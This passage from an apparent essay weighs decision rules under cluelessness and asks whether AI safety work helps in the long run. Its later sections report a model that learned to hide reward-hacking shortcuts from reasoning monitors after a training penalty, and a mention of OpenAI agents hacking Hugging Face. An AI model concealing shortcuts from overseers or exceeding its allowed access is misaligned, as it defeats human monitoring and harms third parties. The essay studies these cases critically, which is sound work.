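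E-admissibility is the least demanding improvement on maximality. It needs no new numbers, shared background does not affect it, and anyone who allows coin tosses and a convex representor is already committed to it. But its guidance is modest. It excludes half-hearted compromises like C, but does not help someone choose between safety work at a company and a campaign for a pause. It also excludes fewer options as the representor widens, because more of them are then best on some function, so it helps people less the more clueless they are.

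The rules that let a small improvement decide between A⁺ and B give more guidance, but each of them violates independence. Taking the midpoint of the differences avoids that violation and still favours A⁺, but it may produce cyclic preferences. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on how bad it is to have no answer. A donor who thinks that any impartial preference must stay the same when irrelevant background facts change should probably go no further than E-admissibility, but someone who finds Vinding's torture example decisive has reason to adopt a rule that gives more guidance.

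All of these rules take an option's expected value over the entire future as their input. If DiGiovanni is right about how vague these values are, combining them better will often not be enough. Bracketing changes the input by leaving out the consequences a person is clueless about.

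## Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

A donor who has no idea how bednets will affect the world in 2500 still knows that they protect children from malaria, and many people feel that she should act on that knowledge. Bostrom's advice to favour near-term aims while one's reasoning keeps reversing would have a similar effect, but he offered it as a stopgap. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop the intuition about the donor into a theory of choice. The paper's four authors include DiGiovanni, who accepts the case for cluelessness.

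A person who follows bracketing sets aside effects because she is clueless about them, not because they are far in the future. She ignores an effect due next year if she is clueless about it, and fully counts one due in a thousand years if she is not. Bracketing is a different account of what she should choose, not a rule of thumb for raising total expected value.

### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues divide the consequences of an action among units that can be better or worse off. Their version of Mogensen's donation example has three units: a child whom bed nets would save, a sick child who would get a wish, and future generations taken together. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and +50 otherwise. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if she pays for nets.

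| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

(The paper starts the range at 0.3 instead of 0.2. On those figures the nets are never better for the future than the wish, so the future has a clear preference and neither version of bracketing would favour the nets. The wider range produces the structure the paper describes.)

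*Bottom-up bracketing* starts with single units:

1. For each unit, check whether every function in the representor agrees on how the two options compare.
2. Set aside the units on which the functions disagree.
3. Add up the value for the remaining units, and prefer an option if this total is higher on every function.

*Top-down bracketing* starts with groups:

1. Find every group of units whose combined value gives a clear comparison. A group can contain one unit, all of them or any number in between.
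2. Keep only the groups that nobody could enlarge without losing the clear comparison.
3. Prefer an option if all these groups favour it. (Some may be tied, as long as at least one favours it and none opposes it.)

Both versions favour the nets here. The functions disagree about future generations, and adding those generations to any group makes the comparison unclear. That leaves only the two children to consider, and for them the nets are worth 10 and the wish 1.

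### Where the two versions disagree

In another of the paper's examples, options X and Y affect only three people, here called Ann, Bea and Carl. The results depend on an event E that the chooser knows nothing about, so her credence in it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 1, Bea 10, Carl 0 | Ann 1, Bea 0, Carl 10 | 11 |
| Y | Ann 0, Bea 0, Carl 20 | Ann 0, Bea 20, Carl 0 | 20 |

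Let p be the probability of E. For Bea, X is worth 10p and Y is worth 20 × (1 − p), so X is better for her only if p is above 2/3. For Carl, X is better only if p is below 1/3. Which option is better for Bea, and which for Carl, depends on the probability function, so bottom-up bracketing sets both people aside and favours X because it is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing favours Y, because the three people together get 20 from Y and 11 from X on every function.

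Y's total is higher whether or not E happens, which decision theorists call statewise dominance. Kollin and colleagues reject bottom-up bracketing because it can favour X anyway. Following the overall total when it is clear, and bracketing from the bottom up otherwise, doesn't solve the problem. Adding a fourth person with sufficiently uncertain prospects would make the overall total unclear, and this rule would favour X again, even though Bea and Carl together still get 20 from Y and only 10 from X.

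Top-down bracketing has its own oddity. Add Dan, who like Ann gets 1 from X and nothing from Y. The rule favours X for Ann and Bea as a pair and for Carl and Dan as a pair, but it favours Y for all four together, by 20 to 12. According to the paper, this happens because Bea and Carl supply a strong reason for Y only when considered together. That is reasonable, but it means that two aid agencies, each responsible for one pair, could both follow the rule and produce the worse total.

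### The case for asking each person

*Bottom-up bracketing: A person-centered response to cluelessness*, the pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the EA Forum competition, defends the version that the paper rejects, on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Given what the chooser believes, Ann can complain if the chooser picks Y. Bea and Carl cannot complain about either choice, because neither option is clearly better for Bea or for Carl. It therefore seems wrong to overrule Ann by considering Bea and Carl together when neither has a complaint.

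The author supports this with a case from Shelly Kagan. There are infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still one person at each level. Someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, although everyone has gained. The case is good evidence that a theory should keep track of who gains, but it does not show that the chooser should ignore a guaranteed gain of 20 because she cannot tell who will receive it.

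A reader of the essay raised a related objection. People turn to bracketing because the functions in the representor conflict, but here they all agree that Y is better in total, and the bottom-up rule still favours X. The author is willing to give up statewise dominance, and thinks that whether the resulting view counts as consequentialist depends on how narrowly one uses the word.

Mogensen questioned whether the argument even favours X. Aldred and Tremlett quote his suggestion to use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under Y. Twiggy is Carl if E happens and Bea if it does not, and gets nothing from X either way, so X is certain to be worse for Twiggy. We can also call the other person "Stumpy", who gets 10 from X and nothing from Y. With Ann, Twiggy and Stumpy as the units, every comparison is clear, nobody drops out, and bottom-up bracketing favours Y by 20 to 11, even though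 only the names have changed.

The natural reply is that Bea and Carl are people, while Twiggy is only a description. This reply works for people who already exist. But a donor can think about the people of 2500 only through descriptions, such as "whoever will live in this valley", so the reply is weakest for the people she is most clueless about.

### Persons, moments and places

Almost any act changes who will be born, so many future people will exist only if the donor buys nets, and many others only if she does not. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, each of these people who would be happy has a clear stake in the option that leads to their existence. But nobody knows how the numbers and probabilities on the two sides compare. Bottom-up bracketing includes all these people, so the total is unclear. Under top-down bracketing, large groups favour opposite options, so the donor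 gets no guidance from either method.

She could deny that existence and non-existence are comparable, and leave such people out. But then the terrible suffering that would fill someone's whole life would give her no reason not to create that person. The essay rejects this as unacceptable and would accept an unclear verdict when people with clear stakes oppose one another. On this view, the rule is not defective if it gives no guidance in such cases, but how often real donors face them remains an open question.

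Kollin and colleagues mention several alternatives to whole persons. One is to match people across possible futures by their moral role, so that a child born if the donor buys nets has a "counterpart" who is born if she does not. Another is to use regions of space and time. A small region of the Earth in 2500 might contain one happy person if she buys nets and a different one if she does not. She cannot tell which is more likely, so she sets the region aside and can decide based on the near-term benefits. Jesse Clifton, a co-author, thinks using regions is much more likely to produce guidance than using persons, but he finds this unfortunate because a region of space has no moral importance in itself.

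A third possibility is to bracket by short episodes of a person's life. A reader of the essay described an action that gives him a tasty snack now, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and changes the chance of a lasting dictatorship in an unknown direction. Because of the possible dictatorship, the action could make the injured person's life better or worse overall, so bracketing by persons sets that person aside. The reader will be dead by then, so his snack still counts, and bracketing by persons favors the action. If the units are episodes instead, the injury can still count against it.

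DiGiovanni also prefers moments of life to whole persons, because he finds them a more plausible source of altruistic reasons. But a moment in a future life depends on chance as much as the person who lives it does. He told the competition's organisers, Aldred and Tremlett, that he was pessimistic about getting guidance from the best-motivated versions, because bednets seem good for some far-future people and bad for others.

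The paper itself reaches the more hopeful conclusion that bracketing generally favours near-term work, because people are usually less clueless about its effects. Longtermists can answer that some outcomes, such as extinction, would settle the future permanently, and that it is clear whether they are bad. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing the value of an outcome is not enough if one cannot tell how the available actions affect its probability. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for instance, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

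Near-term work can have the same problem, though. In Clifton's example, a campaign against eating meat would spare farmed animals but might increase the number of wild animals by leaving them more land. If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, the effects on farmed animals count for the campaign and the effects on wild animals count against it, and the donor may be unable to weigh one against the other. She still has to study such side effects if she uses bracketing.

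### Going round in a circle

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. The paper's example involves two people, and the chooser again knows nothing about E.

| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| J | First person 2, second person 2 | First person 2, second person 10 |
| K | First person 1, second person 20 | First person 1, second person 2 |
| L | First person 0, second person 10 | First person 0, second person 20 |

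It is unclear whether J or K is better for the second person, so only the first person's interests count, and J beats K. K beats L for the same reason. But L is better than J for the second person whatever happens, by enough to outweigh the first person's loss, so L beats J. The ranking is circular because the first two comparisons leave out the second person, while the third counts both people.

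If all three options are available at once, Kollin and colleagues suggest forbidding an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This permits J, K and L. A series of choices is more troublesome. Suppose the chooser has J and can swap it for J⁻, which is slightly worse for both people. If she refuses, she can swap J for K, and if she refuses that too, she can swap J for L. She foresees that she would take L at the last step, so at the middle step she would take K, which beats L. Her first choice is therefore between J⁻ and K. J⁻ beats K, so she ends up with J⁻, although she could have kept J by refusing every swap.

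The paper solves this by comparing whole plans and first excluding any that has a lower total value than another on every function. L has a higher total than J or J⁻ on every function, so plans that end in J or J⁻ are excluded. Bracketing then selects K over L. This prevents the loss, but she must choose K over J⁻ even though bracketing, applied to those two alone, favours J⁻. The authors accept this because they think clear comparisons of total value should take priority. They are less sure how the rule should handle research. A donor might be able to resolve her cluelessness about a group she now sets aside, but the rule may not recommend the research even when it seems obviously worthwhile.

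### Setting aside whole moral views

In October 2025 DiGiovanni proposed a different use of the idea, *metanormative bracketing*, which applies it to normative views. He takes a normative view to combine a moral theory with principles about what to believe and how to decide. He starts with a person wondering whether to kick a puppy. The cruelty might shock an onlooker into working harder to prevent human extinction, or do the opposite. An impartial consequentialist with imprecise credences has no verdict on the kick, but almost everyone has some confidence in other views that forbid it.

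One popular way to act under moral uncertainty is to score how strongly each view supports an option, weight the scores by one's confidence in the views, and add them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 90 percent confidence in impartial consequentialism, under which kicking scores anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 relative to not kicking. She has 10 percent confidence in following her conscience, under which kicking scores −10. The weighted sum runs from −901 to +899, so her cluelessness under consequentialism leaves her clueless overall.

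DiGiovanni applies the top-down procedure to the views by finding the largest groups of them that together give a clear verdict, then preferring an option that is better according to all those groups. Here only conscience is left, so the agent should not kick the puppy. When several views remain, she still weighs them by how much is at stake according to each, so the procedure does more than break ties.

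He argues that views are a less arbitrary unit than persons or places, because reasoning about moral uncertainty already begins by asking what each view implies. But people can divide views in more than one way. In Kuutti Lappalainen's example, an engineer called Elena has found a dangerous flaw in a product. She can leak it to the press, which would have the best consequences, or report it internally, which is more loyal. A mildly partial consequentialism supports leaking by between 27 and 120 weighted points, and virtue ethics supports the internal report by 28. The two views conflict, and combining them gives no clear verdict, so both actions are permissible.

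Elena could instead split each view in two:

| View | Weighted support for leaking |
|---|---|
| Impartial consequentialism | +30 to +90 |
| Partial consequentialism | −3 to +30 |
| Virtue ethics that stresses honesty | −8 |
| Virtue ethics that stresses loyalty | −20 |

The total is the same as before, but the largest groups with a clear verdict are now the three trios that include impartial consequentialism. All of them favour leaking, so leaking is required. DiGiovanni acknowledges that how one divides the views can matter, and claims only that plainly immoral acts stay forbidden under every division.

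Bracketing also doesn't guarantee a turn towards near-term work. Someone with even slight confidence in precise credences about the far future still has a view on which it is clear what to do and the stakes are apparently astronomical. DiGiovanni replies that the stakes on different views are not on a common scale, and that the reasons for the precise credences are too weak to give them so much influence. He admits that someone could reasonably disagree. The choice therefore depends heavily on how a person compares stakes across views, which bracketing does not settle.

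Lappalainen's own proposal, *Lexical filtering*, came first among the shortlisted essays that Aldred and Tremlett list after the prizewinners. It is for people who put some values strictly before others, such as a utilitarian who cares about honesty but would not give up any welfare for it. This utilitarian first applies maximality to welfare and discards the options it rules out. She then applies it to honesty among the remaining options, and so on down her list of values. If she cannot rank two charities by their effects on welfare, she gives to the more honest one.

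This method needs no weights and sets no view aside, since she still rules out every option that welfare gives her grounds to exclude. She also doesn't have to decide how to divide her values, because they divide wherever she refuses to trade one for another. But the method doesn't help someone who would trade a little welfare for a great deal of honesty, since she has no such division between them, or someone who cares only about impartial welfare.

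Lexical filtering can also produce circles, and an unchosen option can affect the choice. Suppose charity P does more for welfare than charity Q on every function, while charity S cannot be ranked against either on welfare. Q is the most honest, then S, then P. In pairwise choices, P beats Q on welfare, Q beats S on honesty, and S beats P on honesty. With all three available, P eliminates Q, and S is then chosen over P. Without P, Q is chosen over S. Lappalainen thinks this is acceptable because P had a real effect on the choice by eliminating Q.

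### Is this still impartial concern?

A blunt objection to bracketing is that it simply ignores the problem of cluelessness. The effects on future generations may be vastly larger than the benefit to one child, and a person who cares about everyone equally can hardly leave most people out. Brian Hedden makes a more precise version of this objection against Super-Strong Pareto, a principle behind bottom-up bracketing. According to this principle, an option is better overall if it is clearly better for someone and not clearly worse for anyone. Hedden objects that when it is unclear which option is better for one person, the options are not tied for that person, so another person's small gain cannot act as a tiebreaker.

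Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes the view of reasons that they reject. On bottom-up bracketing, a person for whom the comparison is unclear gives us no reason to prefer either option. This reply describes the disagreement fairly but gives Hedden no reason to accept their view. Their positive argument is that bracketing gives the intuitive answer about bednets, and a critic who does not share that intuition has little reason to accept the theory.

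The bottom-up essay offers a better reply. If an immense benefit and an equally immense harm are equally likely, they cancel out in expectation, as in Greaves's simple cases. Nobody accuses a donor who then saves a child of neglecting the people whom the benefit or harm would affect. The author asks why, if she can base her choice on the child in that case, she can't do the same when the direction of the larger effects is unclear.

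DiGiovanni agrees that if reasons come from whole persons, those for whom the comparison is unclear give the donor no reason to choose either way. He still doubts that the resulting verdict carries as much weight as one based on effects that cancel out. His doubt seems justified, because a donor who brackets has not compared the two futures as wholes and found one better in expectation, as a donor with exact odds has. Kollin and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that their ranking can be read as a claim about what a person should choose, not about which option is better. On that reading, the donor is required to give to the Against Malaria Foundation when the only alternative is Make-A-Wish, but she has no grounds for thinking that this makes the world better overall.

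A donor who sets aside the effects she is clueless about may have abandoned impartial concern, depending on what she meant by it. She still gives no one less weight for living far away or in the future, and she would count a person in 2500 as fully as a child today if she knew which option was better for that person. That may satisfy someone who takes impartiality to mean equal concern for each individual. But it will disappoint a donor who wanted the whole future to go as well as possible, because she still cannot tell whether her gift makes it better.

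## What can be foreseen about the effects of AI safety work

To apply any rule for acting under cluelessness to AI safety work, a person needs to know how much evidence there is that the work helps in the long run. If she follows her best estimate, she needs this to form one. If she follows maximality, she needs it to tell whether the reasonable probability functions agree, and if she brackets, to tell which effects she is clueless about. The evidence is good enough to judge some effects over a few years. It is very thin for effects over centuries, and the work could plausibly do more harm than good in several ways.

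### Forecasts that came due

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy explains in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* why good evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. The ideal experiment would collect many forecasts of various kinds and then wait at least ten years to see whether they were right. Most people who argue about the subject instead list a few old predictions that look prescient, or a few that failed badly.

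*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, long enough ago to check even those that looked 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability, in steps of 0.1, that each of 21 candidates would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also did this for 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a new border between Russia and Ukraine.

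The researchers chose borders and nuclear arsenals because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12 percent of the nuclear questions (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 23 percent of the border questions. The researchers used a version of the Brier score that counts one squared error per forecast, so a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, compared with 0.5 on the version Lewis used.

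| | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average error | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50 percent that were wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average error | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50 percent that were wrong | 24% | 27% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other forecasters and a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no difference, though both groups did slightly better than the formula. Errors grew with time on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

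These results count against the view that nobody can foresee anything in politics beyond a few years. Tetlock and colleagues don't claim much more than that. They had few participants, who spent about a minute on each country, and they deliberately asked fairly easy questions about what turned out to be a quiet period.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put the chance over the next 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the others put it at 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an error of 0.85 against 0.73. A good record on slow changes is therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee rare catastrophes. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 percent,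 so knowing which group had the better record would hardly change anyone's estimate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project that dealt with existential risk directly. In a tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, explained their forecasts to one another. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much. Lewis hoped that more thought would improve estimates of long-run effects. If it does, one might expect well-informed people who hear each other's reasons to converge somewhat, although four months is a short time.

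The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported the first results in 2025. It covers 38 of the 172 questions in the tournament, in which 169 people took part. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But on average, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the average individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

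Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

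The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-run risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between that accuracy and those views. The AI specialists were more worried about AI and less surprised by its progress. Predicting how fast AI improves is a different skill from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe, so being less surprised does not necessarily make the specialists' worry more trustworthy.

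### What these records leave out

The longest of these records covers 25 years. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who has studied how predictable the far future is, knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Extrapolating from the existing results is also risky, because accuracy declined at very different rates for forecasts about nuclear weapons and forecasts about borders.

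Forecasting tournaments also test predictions of events, while an altruist needs to predict the difference her action makes to them. That requires two forecasts, one for each option, and she can only ever check the one for the option she takes. The difference may also be tiny. Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says q + d. Her average Brier score is then

q × (1 − q) + d²

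so her mistake adds only d². If a year of safety research changes the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, a forecaster who gets the direction of that change wrong adds about 10⁻¹² to her score. No realistic number of questions could detect this. In Mogensen's comparison of two charities, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ was enough to decide the result.

Even a perfect forecast of events leaves out their value. A forecaster who knew that people would settle other planets in 2400 would still have to work out whether that was good.

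Lewis can fairly reply that the skill shown over 25 years is unlikely to vanish completely in the 26th, and that for someone with precise credences even a slight predictive advantage is worth using. The records support some foresight over decades about large, slow changes, but they don't directly support estimates of how a small action will affect the total value of the next thousand years.

### How influence fades

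Even if nobody can forecast far-future events in detail, an action might still change the odds of a lasting outcome. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the value at stake grows faster with time than our ability to influence it shrinks. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he expects to produce 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk.

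He first needs p, the amount by which the second grant raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise that chance by at least 1 percent. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for a thousand years put in 10¹⁶ hours, and $1 million buys about 20,000. The grant's share of the 1 percent is therefore

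p = 0.01 × 20,000 / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is deliberately pessimistic, because early work on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour.

He then allows for events that would cancel the grant's effect. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to survive, or, if the grant fails, another intelligent species might evolve and take humanity's place. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one event per 10,000 years, the effect has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 100,000.

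Let v be the value per year of having a civilisation. If humanity stays on Earth and v stays constant, adding up all the years gives approximately

EV = p × v / r

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 times the value of the health grant. p × v is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and reducing existential risk beats public health only if r is lower than that, meaning that cancelling events happen less than about once every 83 million years. Hardly anyone could be confident that they are so rare. But if humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and reducing existential risk beats public health if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years.

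Uncertainty strengthens the case for the long-run option. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. That possibility alone makes the second grant worth about 47 times as much as the health grant. Tarsney concludes that longtermism probably survives this challenge for people who maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that the result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

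This is a useful answer to Moore's and Smart's idea that effects die away like ripples, because effects that will probably die away may still matter if there is a small chance that they last while the world grows. But the model cannot be used to determine whether the work does good or harm, because Tarsney assumes at the start that p is positive. He notes that p can be negative, but adds that nobody would choose the grant unless she thought it was positive. If p were −2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the example above would give −47 instead of +47. A person whose representor includes both values of p has a range from −47 to +47. Faster fading would bring both ends closer to zero, but they would still have opposite signs.

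### A reversal that somebody measured

Over short periods, people can sometimes check whether a safety measure works. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an example from Google. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. Developers also penalise models during training for getting credit for a task without properly doing it. In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

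After the penalty, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who looked only at the first number would have thought the penalty was a success. The penalty made the reasoning look better while making it less useful for catching shortcuts. Google presents the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

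This is good evidence that a well-meant intervention can damage what it is supposed to protect. People found the mistake in this case because they could count the hidden shortcuts and compare the results. We can't tell from it whether the accident, or Google's decision to publish it, will make the long-run future better. Other developers may avoid the same error and keep a valuable means of oversight, but they may also become more confident in their systems and release stronger ones sooner.

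A simple calculation shows how quickly short-run evidence weakens. Suppose that a chain of n steps connects a near-term benefit to its long-run effect, such as whether companies adopt a technique, whether they then release models sooner, and who gains from that. Each step either preserves the direction of the effect or reverses it. If the chance that a step preserves it is c, the chance that the final effect is also good is

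0.5 + 0.5 × (2c − 1)ⁿ

With c at 0.8, the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent after one step but only 54 percent after five. A person with precise credences can still act on 54 percent if the possible good and harm are equally large. But if she can say only that c is between 0.4 and 0.8 for each step, the final chance ranges from about 49 to 54 percent, and she no longer knows whether to expect good or harm. Experiments like Google's can narrow the range for the first step, and perhaps the second, but later steps depend on how companies, governments and future generations respond.

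### Safety research that speeds up AI

The most familiar way safety research can backfire is by making AI more useful. A system that follows instructions and rarely embarrasses its owner is both safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer, grew partly out of safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the same method and set off a rush of investment.

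ChatGPT also changed the mind of Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make such systems possible. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio recalls that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. A product that safety research helped create may thus have both sped up AI development and turned one of the field's leading researchers into one of its best-known critics.

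Defenders of safety research can reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and would soon have found a way. On this view, safety researchers brought ChatGPT forward by months at most. Some safety research, such as tests that might give a company reasons to delay a release, also has little commercial value.

To judge whether safety research does good overall, one would have to know how much it reduces risk, how much sooner it brings advanced AI, and how much each lost month matters. If a research programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each lost month of preparation raises it by 0.05 points, the programme does good only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than two months. There is reasonable evidence that safety research can speed up AI, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe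 when ChatGPT would have appeared without that research. The estimate for a lost month also depends on the assumption that earlier AI is worse.

### Warnings that create competitors

Warnings that AI is dangerous can also make it sound important. DiGiovanni's examples of past reversals include people whose warnings may have encouraged others to found AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, had got many people interested in building it. He also credited Yudkowsky with helping the AI company DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Researchers who left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, later founded Anthropic.

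Altman's word is not proof, since founders may like to trace their companies to a serious concern. Computers were getting faster and neural networks were improving, so investors would probably have put money into AI even without the warnings. The warnings also created the field of AI safety. Without them, there might be somewhat fewer AI companies today and hardly anyone studying how to control the systems they build.

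The pattern may be continuing. Bengio has founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it and that it plans to secure billions more. He stresses that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is pursuing its own goal, which is to avoid losing control of AI. OpenAI also began as a non-profit concerned with safety. LawZero's technical approach may prove different enough to avoid the same result, but no one could have told from the founders' intentions alone which organisation would make the world safer.

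### The sign of a career

In a letter of October 2026, Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

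Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, made a similar decision a month earlier, leaving to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton thinks that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and mentions a recent incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. The letter and the post are informed opinions and don't measure what safety staff achieve. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he is recruiting.

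People who stay at AI companies can argue that if the careful employees leave, less careful ones will do the work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described a weaker form of this attitude among former colleagues. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon said they accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

Suppose a researcher's work inside a company is worth between −3 and +5, because it improves safety but also helps the company sell more powerful systems. If she left, a replacement would do 90 percent as much good and harm, so her presence is worth between −0.3 and +0.5. The uncertainty about her work therefore matters less the easier she is to replace. If a job at an independent organisation is worth +1 on every probability function, she should leave, even though she does not know whether her present work does more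 good than harm.

The +1 is the weak point of this calculation. METR's evaluations might stop a dangerous release, or might reassure the public about companies that should slow down. LawZero might find a safe design or become one more competitor. A researcher who gives these possibilities much weight has to give the new job a range of values too, which makes the comparison unclear again. If researchers recorded how often internal objections or outside evaluations changed a release, people could compare the two kinds of job over a few years, but they would still have to decide whether the changes were good in the long run.

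### What else happens during a delay

Much of this depends on whether slower progress in AI is better, as Bostrom tentatively guessed in 2014. The argument for delay is that researchers need time to learn how to control advanced systems and governments need time to prepare. Bengio agrees that the world must slow down.

One objection to delay is that if the most careful developers hold back, others may overtake them. American companies make this argument about China, and Bengio adds that each company also makes it about its rivals, claiming that it alone will use the technology morally. He rejects these arguments because neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build AI safely. His point weakens the case for racing but does not remove it. If one developer has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 40 percent chance, neither is ready, but it still matters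 which comes first.

An agreement that bound everyone would avoid the problem. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who campaign for a general slowdown may get only a partial one.

A delay also prolongs any danger that advanced AI would have removed. If that danger is f per year, the chance that it strikes during T years is

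1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If f is 0.1 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, a ten-year delay adds about 1 percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Supporters of delay can answer that AI may create or worsen other dangers instead of removing them, which would make f smaller or even negative.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence often favours developing it quickly, but counts only people who are already alive. A rough calculation shows how much this restriction matters. About 1 percent of living people die each year. If superintelligence would end ageing, a year's delay would lose the living roughly 1 percent of the benefit they can expect, so to be worthwhile for them, the delay has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by up to 1 percentage point. If the benefits would instead continue for a million years of future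 generations, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of the total, and a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points would be enough to justify it.

The paper therefore neither weakens nor strengthens the case for the 2014 guess for someone who gives future people equal weight. The calculation also assumes that the delay reduces the risk. If the delay instead increases the risk, it does more harm the larger the future is.

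### AI that obeys the wrong people

If safety research lets people make powerful AI do whatever they want, a small group could use it to take and keep power. Past dictators all eventually died, and while in power they depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need fewer human helpers and could instruct the systems to preserve the regime after the ruler's death.

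Tarsney's model shows why this could matter more than its probability suggests. He thinks changes to institutions and values usually fade faster than the effect of preventing extinction, because other people can undo them or make them later anyway. AI might remove that limit on how long the worst institutions last. If an ordinary tyranny has a one in a hundred chance of being overthrown each year and an AI-backed one has a one in ten thousand chance, the AI-backed tyranny lasts a hundred times as long on average.

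DiGiovanni included this danger in the illustrative estimates for research on AI control, but gave it little weight. In the first estimate, the added chance of a future run by malevolent humans reduced the benefit of the research by only 0.0002, to 0.0058. The research would do no good on balance if that future were worth −6 instead of −0.2, which would make it three times as bad as the benevolent one is good. Someone who expects a permanent tyranny to create suffering on a vast scale may find that value reasonable.

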